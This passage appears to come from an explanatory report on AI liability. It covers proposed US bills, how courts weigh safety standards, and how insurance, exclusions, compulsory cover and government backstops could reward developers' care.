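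The Senate draft would combine its duty of care with a power to block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced their bill by 1 October (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). It would also make users liable for reckless deployment and clarify when the criminal penalties for hacking apply (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*). Stanciuc describes the developer's duty as putting reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. Recklessness, the standard for users, normally means ignoring a known risk and is much harder to prove than carelessness.

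Representative Lori Trahan's draft would make it easier for third parties, such as a company hacked by someone else's agent, to sue the developer (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). It comes closest to what Bessent told Congress, although he thinks existing law is enough. Democrats are preparing liability bills for the new Congress (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026).

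The Future of Life Institute (2026) wants strict liability for catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems, as with other extremely hazardous activities. It argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only a few laboratories have access to the evidence. This is a good argument, and strict liability would also put more pressure on developers to find unforeseen dangers. But it would not ensure compensation when a developer cannot pay. A framework summarized by The Fulcrum takes the opposite view, that developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. That is reasonable for misuse nobody could prevent, but a blanket rule would also protect a developer that removed a cheap and effective safeguard.

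### Voluntary standards in court

A company that follows NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 can cite that in court even in states without a statutory safe harbor. American courts treat compliance with industry standards as strong but not conclusive evidence of reasonable care, as Fryc explains. In strict liability cases, most states also let juries consider the standards when deciding whether a product was defective.

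A company can be liable even when it follows its industry's usual practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. Most tugs did not carry reliable radios, but the court held the owners liable because the precaution was cheap and obviously useful. A court could likewise hold an AI developer liable for skipping a cheap and obviously useful safety test, even if no other developer runs it.

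Meeting a standard also helps to show good faith when a jury considers punitive damages, but it does not help much if the company knew about the danger. In *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008), a minivan's front seat collapsed backward in a crash and killed a baby. The seat met the federal standard, but the company had known that such seats could injure children and had not warned customers. The Tennessee Supreme Court upheld more than $13 million in punitive damages.

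Fryc thinks courts can decide most strict liability cases about AI by checking whether the company followed widely adopted standards. This seems too optimistic, because NIST's framework lets each company choose how much risk to accept, so following it shows little about whether a particular product was safe. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) suggests that courts treat a system's safety architecture as evidence of how careful its makers were. For example, a classifier that blocks 99% of attacks is better evidence of care than a policy on classifiers.

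Under American evidence rules, a victim generally cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company had been negligent. But this protection does not normally cover the internal test that revealed the fault, so a company that finds a fault and does nothing is in a worse position than one that repairs it.

### How an insurer can reward care

An insurer can ask about a company's safeguards before it offers cover, require an audit, charge careful companies less and refuse the worst ones. Suppose a vendor with weak controls can expect $1 million a year in claims, and good controls would reduce this to $400,000. If the insurer adds 50% for its costs and profit, good controls cut the annual premium from $1.5 million to $600,000. The vendor saves $900,000 a year, more than the $500,000 the controls cost.

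Unlike a regulator, an insurer loses its own money if a sham audit fools it. Insurers have sometimes improved safety considerably. In the nineteenth century, when steam boilers often exploded, Hartford Steam Boiler employed engineers to inspect the ones it insured. But insurance does not automatically improve safety. Cyber insurers relied for years on short questionnaires, and many required basic protections such as multifactor authentication only after ransomware claims had cost them a lot of money.

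An insurer also cares only about harm it may have to pay for. If rejected job applicants seldom sue, the insurer has little reason to ask whether an employer's hiring tool is fair. New laws can change that. In *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk*, Ryan, Vance and Boley (2026) advise underwriters to follow state bills because several 2025 laws gave people new rights to sue over AI.

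### Exclusions and new policies

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary liability policies. Many companies have assumed that these policies cover AI because the policies do not mention it. W.R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion of AI-related claims for some of its professional and management liability policies. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that W.R. Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

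Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, Armilla began offering a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays for legal claims if an AI tool performs much worse than it did at first. For example, it might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched the same year, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits.

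Exclusions could improve safety if they push companies to buy separate AI cover, because the insurer then has to ask how the AI works. But a company may go without insurance instead, in which case no insurer asks. The new policies also suit ordinary failures better than catastrophes. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, which would pay for 0.3% of a $100 billion loss. One of the newspaper's sources said the cover was much smaller.

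Insurers have three reasons to be cautious. First, they have few past claims from which to estimate future ones, and a new AI model can make those past claims irrelevant within months.

Insurers also face the risk that many customers will suffer a loss at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a given year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If the companies all use the same model and any fault affects them all, it will usually pay nothing, but one year in 100 it will owe $1 billion. The average annual payout is the same in both cases, but a $1 billion loss can bankrupt the insurer.

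An insured company may take less care, which economists call moral hazard. Insurers limit this by making customers pay part of each loss and by checking their safeguards, but checking an AI developer is expensive and needs the same scarce experts that regulators want.

### Compulsory cover and a government backstop

A company that could never pay for a catastrophe has little reason to insure against one, since most of the benefit would go to the victims. Legislators could therefore make insurance compulsory, as they do for drivers. The European Parliament proposed this for operators of high-risk AI in 2020, but the Commission left it out of its liability proposals.

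The nuclear industry offers a more ambitious model. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each American nuclear site must have $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator contributes, up to a total of about $16 billion. This gives operators a reason to watch one another and probably helped their system of peer inspections work. AI developers in a similar pool might accept inspections by rivals, or at least by a shared body of experts.

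An insurance pool still has a limit, so some proposals add government insurance. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers began excluding terrorism from their policies, and Congress agreed to pay most of their losses from very large attacks. In 2024, the researcher Cristian Trout proposed that governments insure AI developers against risks no private insurer will accept. Developers would have to join, and their fees would depend on experts' estimates of the danger each one posed.

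The most serious objection to compulsory insurance is that nobody can set the right price. If a developer needs $10 billion of cover and the chance of a total loss is one in 1,000 a year, a fair annual premium is $10 million. If the chance is one in 100, it is $100 million. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could pay either premium, but the higher one would take a fifth of the revenue of a company that brings in $500 million. Insurers facing this much uncertainty might refuse to cover anyone, and compulsory insurance would then amount to a ban, even though no legislature had voted for one.

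A government backstop avoids that problem but can turn into a subsidy. If the fees are too low, taxpayers bear the risk while developers keep the profit, and lobbyists will argue for lower fees. The Price-Anderson Act also limits the nuclear industry's liability, which weakens its incentive to prevent the worst accidents.

Another option is to separate compensation from deterrence. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) distinguishes assigning blame, using markets to govern risk and getting relief to victims quickly. A fund paid for by developers could compensate victims without a long lawsuit, then recover the money from any careless developer. That would help people who suffer moderate harm from AI agents.

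For now, legislators could require large developers to carry as much liability insurance as they can buy at a reasonable price, perhaps a few hundred million dollars, and to publish the amount. This would be too little to pay for a catastrophe, but it would give at least one insurer a financial reason to examine each developer's safeguards. Supervisors could also use the premiums to see which developers insurers consider careful.
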